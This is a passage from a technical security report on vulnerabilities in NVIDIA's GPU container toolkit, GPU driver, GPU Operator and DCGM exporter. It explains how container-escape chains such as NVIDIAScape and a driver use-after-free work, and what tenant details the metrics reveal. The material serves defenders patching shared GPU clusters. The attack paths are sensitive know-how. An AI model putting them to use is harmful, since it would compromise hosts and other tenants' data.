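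The attacker did not need the precise timing that flaws of this type often require, because the toolkit itself made the necessary change, in a predictable order. The toolkit also selected libraries by name without checking that they were regular files, which made the substitution easier.

The host's files were read-only in the container, but that restriction does not apply to sockets. Wiz used Docker's socket to start a second, privileged container, which could write to the host's files. An attacker needed control of an image that ran on a vulnerable node. Tenants on a shared GPU cluster have that control if they are allowed to run their own images. Elsewhere, an attacker would have to tamper with an image that people already use or persuade someone to run a malicious one.

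In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Wiz researchers Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) showed what an attacker could reach through the flaw at two cloud providers. At Replicate, a company that runs AI models for its customers, they escaped from their own model's container and found a password in the node's files for a central Redis database, which queued work for other customers' models. An attacker could have used it to read or interfere with other customers' prompts and the models' outputs. On DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, the node held Kubernetes credentials that let the researchers list more than 700 nodes and reach customers' secrets, source code and models. The researchers reported the problems and worked with both providers to fix them.

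Wiz confirmed that the flaw could expose host files even in gVisor, a Google sandbox that places an extra kernel between a container and the host. The attack's next step, through Docker's socket, needed changes on some Linux distributions.

NVIDIA's fix made the toolkit skip directories and symbolic links when it mounted libraries. Containers in CDI mode were never exposed because they did not use the affected code.

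### CVE-2025-23359: the gap in the fix

The fix stopped the attack as Wiz had built it, but the toolkit still mounted files from a place that an attacker could change. Yupeng (2025), in *CVE-2025-23359*, a notice from Huawei to a public security mailing list, explains that an attacker could bypass the new restriction by exploiting a race condition with a shared volume, which is storage that more than one container can use. A program in one container could alter files on the volume while the toolkit was setting up another.

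Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* gives a similar account. The company's researchers examined the September patch in October 2024 and found that two malicious images, linked through a volume, could still reach the host's file system. The attack then continued as before, through the container runtime's socket. NVIDIA's own security team also identified the problem, and Wiz kept the technical details of CVE-2024-0132 private until a better fix was ready.

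The attacker now also needed two cooperating containers, a shared volume and good timing, which is probably why the score fell from 9.0 to 8.3. Many tenants could still meet those conditions, since Kubernetes users routinely share volumes between containers and can retry a failed attempt. The flaw affected every toolkit version from 1.0.0 to 1.17.3, so administrators who had promptly installed the September fix were still exposed until they updated again in early 2025.

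In version 1.17.4, NVIDIA disabled the risky operation by default instead of adding another check. The toolkit no longer mounts compatibility libraries from the image, although they remain at their original location in the container. Administrators can restore the old behaviour with the `allow-cuda-compat-libs-from-container` setting. According to Trend Micro, version 1.17.4 is vulnerable only with that setting on.

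The European research computing federation EGI (2025) raised the flaw's rating from high to critical for its own infrastructure on 26 February 2025. It gave sites until 6 March to patch, apply a workaround or remove the software, and sites that failed to act risked suspension. A CVSS score doesn't account for how many untrusted users run code on a system, so EGI had to assess that itself.

Trend Micro also found a problem that could take a node out of service. Docker containers with a certain type of shared mount left entries in the host's mount table after they stopped. The table grew until Docker could not start new containers and users could not log in to the host. It was unclear whether Docker or the Linux kernel was the cause. In toolkit version 1.16.2, NVIDIA had fixed a related fault in which one of the toolkit's graphics libraries left mounts behind.

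### The lesser flaws of 2024

CVE-2024-0133, which NVIDIA disclosed alongside CVE-2024-0132, let an image create empty files on the host. This might disrupt a program that reacts to a file's existence but wouldn't normally give an attacker control. Wiz's *CVE-2024-0134*, from November 2024, describes a flaw with a similar effect. The toolkit creates some symbolic links as a container starts, and a crafted image could make it place files on the host. NVIDIA's fix keeps those links inside the container's file system.

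CVE-2024-0135 was more serious. A crafted image could modify a program on the host, according to *CVE-2024-0135* (2025) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. NVIDIA's release notes suggest that the program was `ldconfig`, which builds an index of the libraries available in a container. Since version 1.17.3, the toolkit has run a temporary copy of the host's `ldconfig` so that a container can't reach the original.

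The remaining two flaws depended on non-default settings. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0136* (2025) describes a flaw that could give an image read and write access to host devices, and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0137* (2025) describes one that could let an image run code in the host's network namespace. NVIDIA fixed both in a release that also stopped the toolkit from accepting an `ldconfig` path inside the container unless an administrator allows it.

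### CVE-2025-23266: a hook that trusted the image's environment

In May 2025, Wiz researchers Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari demonstrated a new escape at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking competition. They won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. NVIDIA published the flaw and its fix on 15 July, and Wiz released the details two days later, calling the flaw NVIDIAScape.

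The cause was a detail of the OCI standard. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the runtime can call different types of hook at several points. A "prestart" hook starts in a clean context, while a "createContainer" hook inherits the container's environment variables unless configured not to. These variables are named settings that programs read when they start, and the author of an image can set them in advance. The toolkit used a createContainer hook, `enable-cuda-compat`, to set up the compatibility libraries, and ran it with root privileges on the host.

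NVIDIA had in effect assumed that the host controlled the environment of a hook running on it. On Linux, an environment variable can make a program load an additional library of the user's choice. An image that set this variable could make the hook load an attacker's library with the hook's privileges. The hook also started in the container's root directory, so the attacker could include the library in the image. The attack required no race condition or memory corruption, and Wiz needed only three lines of build instructions besides the library.

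An attacker must first be able to run low-privileged code on the target, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025). A tenant who is allowed to start a GPU container from an image of their choice meets that condition. The attack arrives in the image, so it can reach a node that is not exposed to the internet. Wiz therefore advised administrators to prioritize patching hosts that run public or untrusted images.

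Protecting against CVE-2025-23359 could expose a node to NVIDIAScape. NVIDIA's bulletin, which CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces, lists every toolkit version up to 1.17.7 as affected by NVIDIAScape, but versions before 1.17.5 only in CDI mode. Huawei's notice had recommended CDI mode as a way to avoid CVE-2025-23359, so administrators who followed that advice without updating were exposed to NVIDIAScape. Those who updated to 1.17.5 and stayed in the ordinary mode became exposed too. At the time, only a small group knew of the flaw.

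The sources disagree about which GPU Operator release contains the fix. NVIDIA names 25.3.1, Wiz lists that version as affected, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) gives 25.3.2 as the first fixed version. Administrators can instead check which toolkit version is on their nodes, because the GPU Operator lets them set it separately. An older Operator can therefore deploy the fixed toolkit, and a newer one might still be set to deploy an older toolkit. NVIDIA also gave administrators who could not update immediately a way to disable the hook.

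The same bulletin covered CVE-2025-23267, which two researchers at Huawei Cloud found in another hook, `update-ldcache`. This hook refreshes the container's index of libraries, and a crafted image could make it follow a link to a location where it should not write. NVIDIA lists data tampering and denial of service as possible effects, but not code execution. It suggests disabling the `enable-cuda-compat` hook as a workaround for both flaws, but this flaw is in `update-ldcache`, so updating is safer.

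### Another race in 2026

NVIDIA had meanwhile begun to change how the toolkit handles files. NewReleases' *NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.18.1* lists a switch to `os.Root`, a Go feature that confines file operations to one directory. An operation that tries to leave the directory fails when it runs, so the program doesn't rely on a path staying the same after it has been checked. This is a more thorough defence than another rule about symbolic links, at least for the operations that use it.

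On 1 July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-24260, another gap between check and use, with a score of 8.5. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 and GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1 as affected. An attacker might be able to execute code, gain higher privileges and tamper with data. NVIDIA's short description doesn't identify the file operation or the mode involved, so administrators can't tell from it whether their settings protect them. It is also unclear whether the faulty code used `os.Root`.

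Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists toolkit version 1.19.1 as the fixed version and offers no workaround. Amazon had a corrected package for its Linux distribution on 20 July (AWS, *CVE-2026-24260*, 2026). Amazon rated the flaw at 8.3, slightly below NVIDIA's score, because the two companies assumed different attackers. NVIDIA assumed someone with a low-privileged account who needs no help from a user, which is closer to a tenant on a shared cluster. Amazon assumed someone with no account who needs a user to do something, such as run an image.

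More flaws may be disclosed. The page *nvidia / nvidia-container-toolkit* on huntr, a site that pays researchers to report flaws in AI software, lists several reports from March and May 2026 whose titles describe container escapes. Some concern the hooks that CDI mode uses, including one about following symbolic links and one about a race condition. The site marks some of the reports as pending and others as duplicates of earlier ones. The listings don't confirm that the flaws are real, and one or more might describe CVE-2026-24260. But researchers are now examining CDI mode, which seemed the safer option in 2024.

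### How many systems were vulnerable to NVIDIAScape

Wiz estimated that about 37% of cloud environments could be vulnerable to NVIDIAScape. The figure came from an analysis of more than 100,000 public cloud environments, according to SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw*. Reports that repeated the figure tended to drop the qualification. The Hacker News, for example, reported that the flaw "affects 37% of cloud environments".

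Ten months earlier, Wiz had given a figure of over 35% for CVE-2024-0132. The two figures are probably close because almost every installation is out of date when a fix has only just been released, so both mostly reflect how many organisations use the toolkit. If Wiz counted by version number alone, the 37% would include toolkits older than 1.17.5 running in the ordinary mode, which NVIDIAScape did not affect. An "environment" is also a loose unit, since a company with one GPU server for experiments might count as much as a provider with thousands of shared nodes.

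Ashur and Hassan (2025), researchers at another security company, Upwind, thought the danger was much smaller. In *Understanding the NVIDIAScape (CVE‑2025‑23266) Container Toolkit Vulnerability*, they pointed out that an attacker must already be able to run a container on a node that has a GPU and the toolkit. They also argued that administrators can switch off the only vulnerable hook, and that updating the toolkit is easy and needs no new driver. When a node is a virtual machine, as in many managed Kubernetes services, they wrote, an attacker who escapes the container is still inside that machine.

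These are good reasons to doubt that 37% of environments faced an imminent attack. For a company that runs only its own images on its own GPU nodes, NVIDIAScape was mainly a danger if a malicious image got in through a compromised supplier or a careless download.

The objections are much weaker on nodes that tenants share. Tenants pay to run containers there. The hook may be optional, but NVIDIA told administrators to opt out of it, so it was on by default. If two tenants' containers run on the same virtual machine, its boundary doesn't separate them. It may not protect the rest of the cluster either, as the credentials on DigitalOcean's node showed. A boundary around each tenant would help much more than one around the whole node.

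Wiz's figure is therefore best read as a rough upper estimate of the share of environments that had the vulnerable software somewhere. The share in which one tenant could have attacked another was smaller, but neither Wiz nor Upwind published it. Both companies also had a commercial interest, since Wiz sells a tool for finding vulnerable systems and Upwind told its customers that its product already protected them.

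### What disclosures leave unknown

A bulletin is strong evidence that a flaw existed, because the company that wrote the software has confirmed it and has usually released a fix. Wiz's published research on CVE-2024-0132 and NVIDIAScape adds a great deal because it is detailed enough for others to check the reasoning, and researchers reproduced NVIDIAScape on rented machines in 2026. There is little evidence for CVE-2026-24260 beyond NVIDIA's description and other vendors' acceptance of it.

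Disclosures provide much less information about how often attackers use a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA labels vulnerabilities by whether attacks or public exploit code are known. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes CISA's label for NVIDIAScape, which is "none" and dated 18 July 2025, although Wiz had published its three-line example the day before. An administrator who relied on that label would have underestimated how easily someone could copy the attack. Exploit code for CVE-2024-0132 was also public by February 2025, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Container Toolkit and GPU Operator*.

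For the 2026 flaw, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) records a predicted chance of exploitation below 1%. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260*, which drew on exploit collections as of 13 November 2026, found no reported attacks and no attack traffic at the company's own sensors. OffSeq warns against treating missing evidence as proof of safety. That warning applies especially to this software, because sensors that watch for hostile network traffic would probably miss an attack that arrives in an image a provider has agreed to run. A successful escape may also look like any other container starting up, unless the provider monitors the host.

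The number of disclosures is also a poor guide to how many flaws remain. Researchers at Wiz and Huawei found most of the known ones within about a year. The toolkit may have been unusually weak, or nobody may have examined it closely before. The age of CVE-2025-23359 fits the second explanation at least in part. The known flaws do follow a pattern, since at least six of the ten involved symbolic links or a gap between check and use, and NVIDIA has had to fix that kind of mistake in five separate releases.

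Users may not receive a fix until long after NVIDIA releases it. Tenable's *SUSE SLES15 / openSUSE 15 Security Update* (2026) covers a SUSE package that corrected CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2024-0133 only in February 2026, about seventeen months after NVIDIA's own fix. Tenable's scanner checks the installed version number and does not test the flaws, so it can find machines that lack the update but cannot determine whether a tenant could escape from one of them.

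## Disclosed flaws in the GPU kernel driver

A tenant usually needs a crafted image to exploit the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, and gets one attempt each time a container starts. The kernel driver is exposed to any program in the container for as long as the container runs, including code run by an outsider who has broken into a tenant's web service and never touched the image.

### The interface that GPU containers share

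NVIDIA's driver consists of several kernel modules. The main one, `nvidia`, controls the hardware. Another, `nvidia-uvm`, handles Unified Virtual Memory (UVM), which lets a program use one set of addresses for main memory and GPU memory. Programs reach the modules through device files such as `/dev/nvidia0`, `/dev/nvidiactl` and `/dev/nvidia-uvm`, and a container that uses CUDA needs all three kinds. The program opens a device file and sends it a numbered request, called an ioctl, usually with the address of a block of data. The module reads that data and acts on it with full kernel privileges.

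An attacker who can corrupt kernel memory can change which user a process runs as or move the process into the host's namespaces. From there, the attacker can reach every tenant on the node, including those on other GPUs or MIG instances.

Removing privileges from the driver pod leaves this exposure in place, because tenants' requests to the device files do not pass through the pod. Those privileges matter if an attacker gets into the pod. Installing the driver directly on the host gives tenants the same interface. Filtering system calls with seccomp, a Linux feature that container runtimes use, helps only a little. A seccomp filter can check an ioctl's number but not the data its argument points to, and NVIDIA's driver puts many different commands in that data. Blocking the number would stop CUDA from working.

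### The flaws of May 2026

NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* of 19 May 2026 covered CVE-2026-24187, which scored 8.8 and was the most severe of that month's driver flaws. It is a "use after free" flaw, in which the driver releases a piece of memory but later uses it again through an old pointer. If an attacker can put data into that memory in the meantime, the driver will treat the data as its own.

According to the CVE Program's official record, *CVE-2026-24187* (2026), an attacker needs only local access and low privileges, which any tenant with a container has, and no other user has to do anything. NVIDIA marked the flaw's scope as "changed", meaning the damage can extend beyond the vulnerable component. If the scope were unchanged, the other ratings would give a score of 7.8, the same score the UAE Cyber Security Council lists for CVE-2026-24190 from the same bulletin.

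The bulletin covered 15 flaws, but a tenant in a Linux container could reach only some of them. The table sorts them using the descriptions in Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026). The last column is inferred from those descriptions because nobody has published tests of the flaws from inside a container.

| Location | Flaws | Worst effect | Within reach of a GPU container? |
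|---|---|---|---|
| Linux driver, in two cases also Windows | CVE-2026-24187, -24190, -24192, -24193 | Running the attacker's code | Probably |
| Linux driver, in one case also Windows | CVE-2026-24182, -24196 | Crash or hang; -24196 can also leak data | Probably |
| Unified Virtual Memory | CVE-2026-24194, -24195 | Crash or hang | Probably |
| Kernel driver, no operating system given | CVE-2025-33221, CVE-2026-24199 | Crash or hang; the first can also alter data | Possibly |
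| MIG partition management | CVE-2026-24197 | Corrupted data or a hang | Only if the tenant can repartition GPUs |
| Linux driver, for privileged users | CVE-2026-24198 | Limited leak, crash or hang | Unlikely |
| vGPU manager | CVE-2026-24200, -24201 | Running the attacker's code | No, but a virtual machine with a virtual GPU might |
| Windows driver | CVE-2026-24191 | Running the attacker's code | No |

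The four flaws in the first row matter most on a shared node. Three corrupt memory. The fourth, described in the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24190*, is an access control failure in the driver's kernel layer that gives a user improper access to GPU resources. The flaws that only cause a crash or hang are less serious, although a kernel crash stops every tenant on the node.

Cybersecurity Help rated all 15 flaws as low severity, probably because an attacker needs local access first. That makes sense for a single-user workstation, but GPU clouds sell local access, so NVIDIA's rating fits a shared node better. In *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), the security team at OSG, a consortium that pools computing resources for research, similarly told sites to prioritize shared GPU systems and machines that run untrusted workloads.

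There is no public sign that anyone has exploited CVE-2026-24187. As of 26 May, CISA had recorded no known exploitation, though it rated the potential technical impact as total. An automated forecast put the chance of exploitation at about 0.02%. Such forecasts cover all affected machines, including many gaming PCs, so they are a poor guide to the risk on a node shared by unrelated users.

### The September bulletin

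On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in its display driver, the name it uses for the GPU driver on both servers and desktops. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that 63 were high severity and 35 were medium. The flaws were in the kernel layers of the Windows and Linux drivers, firmware and other parts of the software. They included out-of-bounds reads and writes, use-after-free errors, integer overflows and faulty access control.

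The bulletin listed 114 flaws in total, including those in NVIDIA's virtual GPU software. The most severe, CVE-2026-47574, scored 9.9 and was in the Linux vGPU manager, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026). Nodes that run only ordinary containers do not have this component, so the flaw does not affect them. It is the most urgent flaw for administrators who use the GPU Operator to give virtual GPUs to tenants' virtual machines.

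Firmware flaws are harder to classify. Firmware runs on a processor inside the GPU, so an attacker who exploits it would at first control the GPU rather than the host's kernel. But on recent GPUs the kernel driver passes much of its work to that processor, so a tenant's request might reach the firmware through the driver.

The number 98 is therefore an upper limit on the flaws a Linux tenant could reach, since it includes any that affect only Windows. The increase from May to September may only reflect more people searching for flaws, or better tools for finding them, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the driver got worse. An earlier bulletin, in January, also covered Linux (AhnLab's *NVIDIA (GPU Display Driver) Product January 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) lists the affected versions), so administrators of shared nodes had at least three rounds of driver fixes to install in nine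 months.

### Two attacks that went through the driver

In a security bulletin, "escalation of privileges" can mean anything from a theoretical possibility to a working attack. Two published studies show the full attack path.

In October 2025, the French security company Quarkslab published an exploit that combined two flaws in the open-source version of NVIDIA's Linux modules, CVE-2025-23300 and CVE-2025-23280. A program without root privileges asks the UVM module to map a type of memory it doesn't handle properly. The module follows a null pointer, and the kernel kills the thread that made the request. By then, the driver has saved the address of a record that sits on the thread's stack, its temporary working memory, and the crash skips the step that would have removed that address. The kernel frees the stack, the attacker fills the same memory with chosen data, and the driver uses that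 data as if it were the old record. In its demonstration, Quarkslab gained the ability to read and write kernel memory, which is normally enough to become root and escape a container.

The attacker needs an unpatched driver, the open-source modules and access to the device files. The kernel also has to keep running after the first error. Many administrators configure servers to restart instead, and the attack would only crash those machines. NVIDIA has fixed both flaws.

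Researchers at the University of Toronto described the second attack, GPUBreach, in 2026, a year after members of the same group showed that a program on a GPU can flip bits in GPU memory by rapidly reading nearby rows, a technique known as Rowhammer. GPUBreach flips bits in the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use. A changed entry lets the attacker read and write other programs' GPU memory. The attacker then alters data in the host's main memory that the GPU shares with the kernel driver. The driver trusts that data, and memory-safety bugs in the driver turn the false values into writes elsewhere in the kernel, which give the attacker a root shell on the host.

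This attack works under narrower conditions. The researchers tested it on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. Data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use HBM memory instead, on which the group had not produced useful bit flips. A6000 owners can also switch on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits. The last step is more worrying for a shared node because the attacker got past a working IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can touch. This was possible because the driver trusted the shared data.

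### How the Operator replaces a driver

Administrators can update most operands with little disruption, but the driver is different. Linux will not unload a module while a program has one of its device files open, so every program that uses a GPU on the node has to stop first, including the Operator's own monitoring. NVIDIA's *GPU Driver Upgrades* describes a controller that takes each node through a series of states and records the current one in a node label:

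1. `upgrade-required`: the driver pod is out of date, but the controller has not yet acted.
2. `cordon-required`: the controller closes the node to new pods.
3. `wait-for-jobs-required`: it waits for a chosen group of pods or jobs to finish.
4. `pod-deletion-required`: it deletes the pods that hold GPUs.
5. `drain-required`: if that fails and the administrator has allowed it, the controller drains the node, which evicts other pods too.

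A new driver pod unloads the old kernel modules and loads the new ones. The node accepts new pods again once the driver passes the validator's checks.

Before version 26.7.0, the controller could evict GPU workloads and drain the node even when a new release of the Operator's installation package changed only a descriptive label on the driver pod. The controller now compares digests (short fingerprints) of the old and new driver configurations. If they match, NVIDIA says, it closes the node to new pods and restarts the driver pod in place while existing workloads keep running.

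This removes a reason to put off updates to the Operator itself, which often include fixes for other components. Driver fixes are still just as disruptive, because a new driver version changes the configuration. The modules in the kernel may also be weeks older than the driver pod, so administrators should check the version that the kernel has loaded.

### Why updates wait

A large training job can run for weeks across many nodes, and it usually stops if one of them drops out. The job can restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress, but the work since then is lost and all the other GPUs sit idle until it restarts. An administrator who patches a node therefore interrupts a customer's job to prevent an attack that may not happen.

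While the controller waits, the closed node accepts no new pods, but tenants already on it can still reach the old driver until the last protected job ends. If tenants can give their own pods the label that the controller waits for, one of them could also delay the update indefinitely by running a job that never ends.

An upgrade can also stall if too many nodes are already cordoned for other reasons, because they count toward the administrator's limit on how many nodes may be unavailable at once. NVIDIA's *Runbook* describes how NVSentinel, the company's own health monitor, can add to that count. DCGM goes down during a driver upgrade, and NVSentinel treats the outage as a fault and cordons the node. *Driver Pod Restart Causes Init:CrashLoopBackOff When GPU Workloads Are Running*, a bug report by moditanisha22 on an upgrade from 25.3.4 to 25.10.0, describes driver pods that kept failing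 to start on nodes with active GPU workloads. The user had expected the controller to stop those workloads first.

Version 26.7.0 of the GPU Operator has two features that may help with upgrades. Administrators can set a separate upgrade policy for each group of nodes, so they could update shared nodes before nodes with a single trusted tenant. They can also label other GPU programs, such as a separately installed device driver, so that the Operator restarts them during an upgrade.

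### The lag in the default driver

Many clusters run whichever driver the Operator installs by default. When NVIDIA published the May bulletin, the default was 580.126.20, which came with Operator 26.3.0. It was vulnerable, since the first fixed version in that branch was 580.159.03. Operator 26.7.0 changed the default to 595.91.07, which is later than the first fixed version in its branch, 595.71.05. If Operator version numbers reflect the year and month of release, NVIDIA released 26.7.0 no earlier than July, so the default driver had a publicly known flaw for at least six weeks.

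This lag applies to administrators who wait for the Operator's default driver to change. NVIDIA's *Platform Support* lists newer drivers as "recommended" for existing Operator releases once NVIDIA has tested them, and an administrator can choose one by changing the version in the configuration. But the release notes for 26.3.1, 26.3.2 and 26.3.3 list no new default, so a cluster could install every update in that supported series and still run the vulnerable driver.

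The lag after the September bulletin is less clear. One of the fixed Linux versions is 615.71.09, which the Operator has supported since version 26.7.1. Linuxiac's *NVIDIA 615.71 Linux Driver Adds Proton Support for NVIDIA Reflex* (2026) reported that a 615.71 driver was already available on 9 September, three weeks before the disclosure. So an administrator willing to use that branch may have had the fix before the flaws were public. But Linuxiac calls it a "new feature" branch, which cautious administrators tend to avoid on production machines.

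The default driver is still 595.91.07, even in 26.7.2. NVIDIA had a newer driver in that branch by 27 August, according to Linuxiac's *NVIDIA 595.99 Linux Driver Improves Linux 7.0 Compatibility* (2026). That was more than a month before the bulletin, so administrators would be wise to assume that 595.91.07 lacks some of the September fixes until they have checked it against NVIDIA's list for the branch.

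If an administrator upgrades an H100 node from the default driver version to 615.71.09 without rebooting the node or resetting its GPUs, later attempts to change the MIG partitions can fail. NVIDIA recommends a reboot, which also interrupts any work on the node that doesn't use a GPU.

Real fleets can be much further behind than the defaults. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, someone responsible for 11 GPU servers at a financial company asks whether they need the May fix, since the servers have no outside network connection. Network isolation doesn't stop people who are already allowed to run programs on the servers. Based on the version numbers in the post, three servers had the fix and seven did not. The last server, with four H100s, ran version 575.57.08. NVIDIA's record lists no fixed version for the 575 branch, so that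 server would probably have to move to a different branch. Each update also has to go through an offline transfer and a change-control process.

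## What DCGM and its exporter publish, and their disclosed flaws

The attacks on the toolkit and the kernel driver all depend on a programming error, but GPU metrics can reveal information about tenants even when every component works as NVIDIA intended. This is because the exporter is designed to publish readings to whatever connects to it. DCGM and the exporter have also had flaws, some of which offered attackers much more than readings.

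### From the GPU to Prometheus

A reading passes through several programs before an administrator sees it on a graph. The amount of GPU memory in use, for example, takes this route:

1. The kernel driver keeps track of the GPU's memory, and NVML gets the figure from the driver.
2. DCGM's host engine calls NVML at a set interval and keeps the result in a cache.
3. The exporter takes the latest value from the cache, adds labels such as the GPU's identifier and the pod's name, and writes it all as a line of text.
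4. Prometheus fetches the exporter's `/metrics` page on port 9400 and stores each value with the time.

DCGM derives metrics whose names begin with `DCGM_FI_PROF_` from performance counters inside the GPU. One of these metrics is the share of time that the tensor cores (the GPU's units for matrix arithmetic) are busy.

When the host engine runs outside the exporter's process, the exporter can connect to it over TCP, a local Unix socket or VSOCK (a channel between a virtual machine and its host), according to NVIDIA's *Install DCGM Exporter*. A separate host engine has to accept connections, which gives an attacker another interface to attack.

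A short configuration file sets which metrics the exporter publishes. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* lists 25 metrics in the default file, including power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use, utilization, data traffic and hardware errors. Administrators can add many others that DCGM supports.

### How often the readings change

By default, the exporter has the host engine refresh its readings every 30 seconds. Prometheus fetches them on a separate timer. NVIDIA's Helm chart (an installation package for Kubernetes) also sets that timer to 30 seconds and allows 25 seconds for each fetch, according to the copy in the software directory of Chainguard, a container image distributor. The two timers aren't synchronised, so a value can be nearly 30 seconds old when Prometheus receives it.

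An outsider gains little by fetching the page more often, because each request returns the latest cached sample and the values repeat until the next refresh. Someone who can change the exporter's configuration can shorten the refresh interval, and one of NVIDIA's examples reads power and temperature every five seconds. A separate host engine may offer another way, because it can serve several programs at once. If one of them requests faster updates of a reading, the exporter's copy will probably refresh faster too.

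Some clusters may collect readings much more often by accident. Datadog, a monitoring company, publishes instructions that set the exporter's interval variable to 3, perhaps intending one reading every three seconds. The exporter counts in milliseconds, so a user who copies the command requests more than 300 readings a second. The GPU's sensors probably don't produce new values that quickly, but the data could still be far more detailed than the default.

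The default settings still capture some activity between readings, because one of the 25 metrics is a running total of the energy the GPU has used, in millijoules. If the total rises by 9,000,000 millijoules in 30 seconds, the GPU drew 300 watts on average. That average includes any bursts between the two readings, which an ordinary power reading could miss, but it doesn't show when they happened.

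### What the exporter needs from the host

NVIDIA's quickstart command for Docker gives the exporter access to every GPU on the machine and adds `SYS_ADMIN`, the broadest Linux capability. A root process with this capability can mount file systems, and several well-known container escapes use it. The exporter needs `SYS_ADMIN` only for the profiling metrics, which are five of the 25 default metrics.

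The Helm chart grants fewer privileges. It runs the exporter as root with `SYS_ADMIN` but drops every other capability and leaves `hostPID` off. According to a comment in the chart, the exporter can run as an ordinary user with no added capabilities if the profiling metrics aren't needed.

Datadog's Docker command, by contrast, starts the exporter with `--privileged` and access to the host's process list, and mounts the host's `/proc` directory, which holds details of every running process. The command also names an exporter image from March 2023. Anyone who copies it unchanged gives nearly all of the host's root powers to a program that is more than three years old and listens on the network.

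Outside Kubernetes, administrators can have the exporter label its readings with container names. The exporter finds the names through the container runtime's socket, which administrators have to mount into the exporter's container. Access to this socket, like access to containerd's, is roughly equivalent to root on the host.

### One line of metrics

Prometheus's text format puts the metric's name first, then the labels in braces, then the value. This line uses the exporter's documented labels with invented values, and few clusters would produce all of them at once:

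```
DCGM_FI_DEV_FB_USED{gpu="3",UUID="GPU-5b1e07c2",pci_bus_id="00000000:4E:00.0",
device="nvidia3",modelName="NVIDIA A100-SXM4-80GB",GPU_I_PROFILE="3g.40gb",
GPU_I_ID="2",hostname="gpu-node-17",DCGM_FI_DRIVER_VERSION="595.91.07",
namespace="acme",pod="support-bot-finetune-0",container="trainer",
hpc_job="48213"} 31874
```

The value means 31,874 MiB of GPU memory is in use. The line is broken here to fit the page, and a real GPU identifier is longer.

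| Label | What it identifies | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| `gpu`, `device`, `pci_bus_id` | The GPU's number and position in the node | Always |
| `UUID` | One particular GPU | Always |
| `modelName` | The GPU's model | Always |
| `GPU_I_PROFILE`, `GPU_I_ID` | The size and number of a MIG instance | On MIG instances |
| `hostname` | The node | Unless an administrator turns it off |
| `DCGM_FI_DRIVER_VERSION` | The version of NVIDIA's driver | By default |
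| `namespace`, `pod`, `container` | The workload that holds the GPU | When the exporter can match GPUs to pods |
| `hpc_job` | A job in a batch scheduler | When an administrator turns on job mapping |

A GPU's UUID stays the same when the GPU passes from one tenant to the next, so anyone reading the metrics can track it across all its users. An attacker can also compare the driver version with NVIDIA's security bulletins to work out which kernel driver flaws a node still has before running anything on it.

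NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Release Notes* (2026) record that version 4.8.3 renamed the `Hostname` label to `hostname`. Prometheus treats these as different labels, so a rule that removed `Hostname` from the stored data would not remove `hostname` until someone updated the rule.

### How the exporter matches GPUs to pods

The driver has no record of Kubernetes pods, so the exporter's web server gets the list of GPU assignments from the kubelet, which made them. It reads the list through the `pod-resources` socket, as NVIDIA describes, and adds each pod's details to the metrics. The list covers every pod on the node, whichever tenant owns it. NVIDIA's Helm chart turns on this matching of pods to metrics.

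Three optional sources add more detail:

- The Kubernetes API supplies a pod's own labels and unique identifier.
- Files from a batch scheduler supply job numbers, and several jobs can be listed for one GPU.
- Dynamic Resource Allocation supplies the name and namespace of the claim through which a pod obtained its GPU.

Since version 4.8.4, released in September 2026, the exporter can match pods to MIG instances that Dynamic Resource Allocation assigned, provided the instances existed when the exporter started. NVIDIA doesn't support changing a GPU's partitions while the exporter is running and requires restarting the exporter afterwards. Without the restart, readings might carry the wrong pod's name or none at all, so the labels are not perfect evidence of which pod used which MIG instance.

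### Readings from a GPU that several pods share

DCGM can report many metrics separately for each MIG instance. On a time-sliced GPU, a reading for the whole GPU combines the activity of the pods sharing it.

A user on NVIDIA's developer forum ran two pods on one time-sliced GPU with the exporter's setting for shared GPUs turned on. The exporter published a separate line for each pod, but both lines showed the whole GPU's utilization, 95%, and the same power and temperature. The GPU was a GB10, a chip for small desktop systems, so data-centre GPUs may behave differently.

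Readings that combine the activity of several pods give tenants a little privacy from outsiders, who can see which pods share the GPU but not which of them is busy. Tenants have much less privacy from each other, because a tenant whose own pod is idle while the GPU is at 95% utilization knows that the other pods are responsible.

Release 4.5.3-4.8.2 of the exporter, from May 2026, added what NVIDIA calls per-process GPU metrics for time-sharing and MIG. If the name is accurate, an outside reader can tell how much of a shared GPU each pod is using. NVIDIA gives few details, but its full list of the exporter's labels doesn't include a process ID, so the exporter probably collects figures for each process and publishes them under the name of the pod that owns it.

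The exporter would normally have to see the host's processes to connect a process to its pod. The Helm chart has had a `hostPID` option since October 2025, but it is off by default. Administrators who want accurate per-pod figures on shared GPUs may have to turn it on, and the exporter could then also see processes unrelated to GPUs.

### What a reader learns without any inference

Anyone who can open the metrics page on a node with the default metrics and pod matching can read the following directly:

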